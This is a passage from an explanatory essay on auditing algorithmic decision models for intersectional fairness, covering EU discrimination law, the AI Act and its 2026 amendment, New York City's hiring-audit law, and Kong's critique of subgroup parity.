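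A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a lender's training data included so few low-income customers that the model's predictions for them are little better than guesses. A group made up mostly of low-income people will then have a higher error rate than everyone else. But the model is just as bad for low-income people outside the group, so the gap disappears once the auditor controls for income. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also warn that if the records systematically misrepresent some people, an auditor can't detect the resulting errors from the data without knowing how the misrepresentation arose.

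### When the attributes are themselves unfair

Conditioning on an attribute assumes that the attribute is a fair basis for treating people differently. Suppose half of all blue people and half of all green people committed an offence, but the police arrested 80% of the blue offenders and only 40% of the green ones. A model labels everyone with an arrest record as high risk, which is 40% of blue people and 20% of green people. Conditioning on arrest record removes this gap, yet a blue offender is still twice as likely as a green offender to get the label, because the model reproduces the unequal policing.

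Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, argue for comparing groups directly. They say that if oppression has affected people's chances to succeed, a definition of fairness should correct the resulting differences instead of codifying them. They assume that potential doesn't differ substantially between protected groups, which makes parity the natural target.

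The opposing view, infra-marginality, emphasises that risk and ability are distributed differently in different groups. According to *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), this view rests on the assumption that the differences come from effort, talent or choice and are therefore legitimate.

The two sides could agree on every number in an audit and still disagree about whether there was discrimination, because they disagree about what caused the differences between groups. Neither side's assumption suits every attribute. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so an auditor has good reason to doubt that they accurately measure offending. Low income may also result from past discrimination, but a lender who ignores it will make loans that some borrowers can't repay, which harms those borrowers as well as the lender.

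An auditor can at least show the disagreement by reporting the raw gap, then the gap after adding each control, and giving a reason for each control. In the policing example, the gap is 20 points before controlling for arrests and zero afterwards. Readers who distrust the arrest data can then use the 20-point figure. Boxer and colleagues add that correcting the model may not be the best response to a gap that starts outside it, and recommend considering wider changes in policy.

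### Indirect discrimination in European law

Under European law, discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. As Holstege and colleagues explain, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The organisation using the rule can justify it by showing that it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim.

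A subgroup search can provide evidence that a group is disadvantaged, but it doesn't address whether the disadvantage is justified. Preventing grant fraud is a legitimate aim, for example, but Holstege and colleagues note that DUO's formula lacked justification. An auditor can partly test whether a disputed attribute is necessary by retraining the model without it. If the gap between groups halves and the model still catches almost as much fraud, the organisation will struggle to argue that it needed the attribute.

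It can be hard to bring a discrimination claim based on a combination of characteristics. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a pension rule could not discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it didn't discriminate on either ground alone. A claim based on race and age combined might therefore fail against the model in the opening table, which treats races equally and age bands equally but refuses most young blue people. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination on combined grounds, but it covers only pay and requires sex to be one of the grounds.

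### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" in their data. Němeček and colleagues call the Act deliberately vague about what bias means. The Act doesn't specify whether an auditor should use raw or conditional gaps, or whether to search intersections.

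The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It postponed the high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, so this duty isn't yet binding in late 2026, but discrimination law already applies.

The amendment also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to providers and deployers of other systems and models. A provider of a high-risk system must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Mondaq's *Digital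 Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators restored the strict necessity standard.

A search that includes ethnicity or health needs the exception, but one over age and sex alone doesn't, because they are not sensitive data in this sense. The condition about other data could cause disputes. A company might have to explain why it can't do what Holstege and colleagues did, which was to cluster people without using their ethnicity and then compare the clusters with anonymised statistics. The company could answer that the worst-treated cluster in that study mixed students of different backgrounds and couldn't show directly how the score treated each background. The duty to delete the data also makes it harder to check the following year whether the same group is still at a disadvantage.

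### Intersections in New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific, and since July 2023 it has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other judgments.

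The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the rule is a rough guide, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to meet it.

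The audits cover two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations, so an auditor can list every intersection without a search. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This supports looking beyond single attributes, although some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because comparing 14 groups with the highest-scoring one gives more opportunities for a low ratio than comparing the two sexes.

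Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If a racial group makes up 3% of applicants, half of them women, the auditor has to report a ratio for the whole group but can omit the separate ratios for men and women. The audits often left out Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. The law also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy.

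Missing data cause even more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. For the audits that disclosed how many such applicants there were, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could be. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be if these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

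For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 10% could therefore interview two groups at very different rates even though the audit shows equal rates.

### How people interpret the results

A person has to interpret the groups a search finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They showed 15 participants a total of 40 groups of images, found by two algorithms that look for related inputs on which a model makes many errors, and asked them to suggest where an object-detection model performed badly. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but participants had trouble forming hypotheses from the images. The study was small, and it concerned errors on images, not whether a model had treated anyone unfairly.

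A readable rule makes the group easier to describe but doesn't prevent mistakes about the cause, as when Bajaj and colleagues attributed the German Credit gap to sex.

The New York audits show how people can overstate reassuring results in practice. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result green although the audit used only test data, not data from the tool's actual use. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These examples don't show how often people overstate results, but vendors and their auditors have an obvious incentive to do so.

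A more useful experiment would give practitioners some groups with a planted bias, some with gaps due to chance, and some with gaps that base rates explain. Researchers could then count how often the practitioners judged each kind of group to have been discriminated against.

### Is parity across subgroups the right goal?

Kong objects to the whole idea of defining intersectional fairness as parity among ever smaller groups. Her argument has three parts.

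She first argues that Black women are at a disadvantage because racism and sexism interact, not because two columns in a dataset intersect. In one well-known test, commercial face-recognition systems had error rates of 21–35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Splitting people into finer groups reveals such a gap but doesn't explain why the training images were mostly of white people and men. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of research on AI fairness, similarly finds that many papers reduce intersectionality to subgroup parity, with little discussion of the groups' social context.

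Kong next argues that if an auditor keeps adding attributes, the groups shrink until each contains a single person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already define more than a billion combinations. If the auditor stops earlier, the stopping point is arbitrary, which Kong considers a new form of the gerrymandering that subgroup audits were supposed to prevent. She particularly objects to excluding groups for being too small for reliable statistics, since oppression may be the reason they are small.

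Finally, Kong denies that parity is enough for fairness. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy programme, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, ten men and one woman. The discrimination score is zero, but Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women, given how few Black women the field has allowed to succeed.

The best reply to the first argument is that somebody has to find a gap before anyone can investigate its causes. Researchers found the face-recognition gap by comparing subgroups, and Kong herself calls that work groundbreaking. Her criticism still applies to an organisation that equalises the rates and does nothing more.

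*Intersectional Fairness* (2023) addresses the dilemma with a method that examines groups at every level of detail together, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a level in advance. The exact searches described earlier also make it easier to handle many groups. But no algorithm can supply the missing records for a group of five people, or choose which attributes to collect. Němeček and colleagues argue that the larger groups are still worth checking. That is a good reason to run the search, but it doesn't justify calling a model fair to the groups that the search left out.

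The third argument is about what justice requires, and a better search can't settle it. Someone who thinks an admissions process should give equally qualified applicants equal chances will reject Kong's remedy. The remedy would also be hard to adopt in the US, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. But her example shows that a score of zero can't prove a decision fair.
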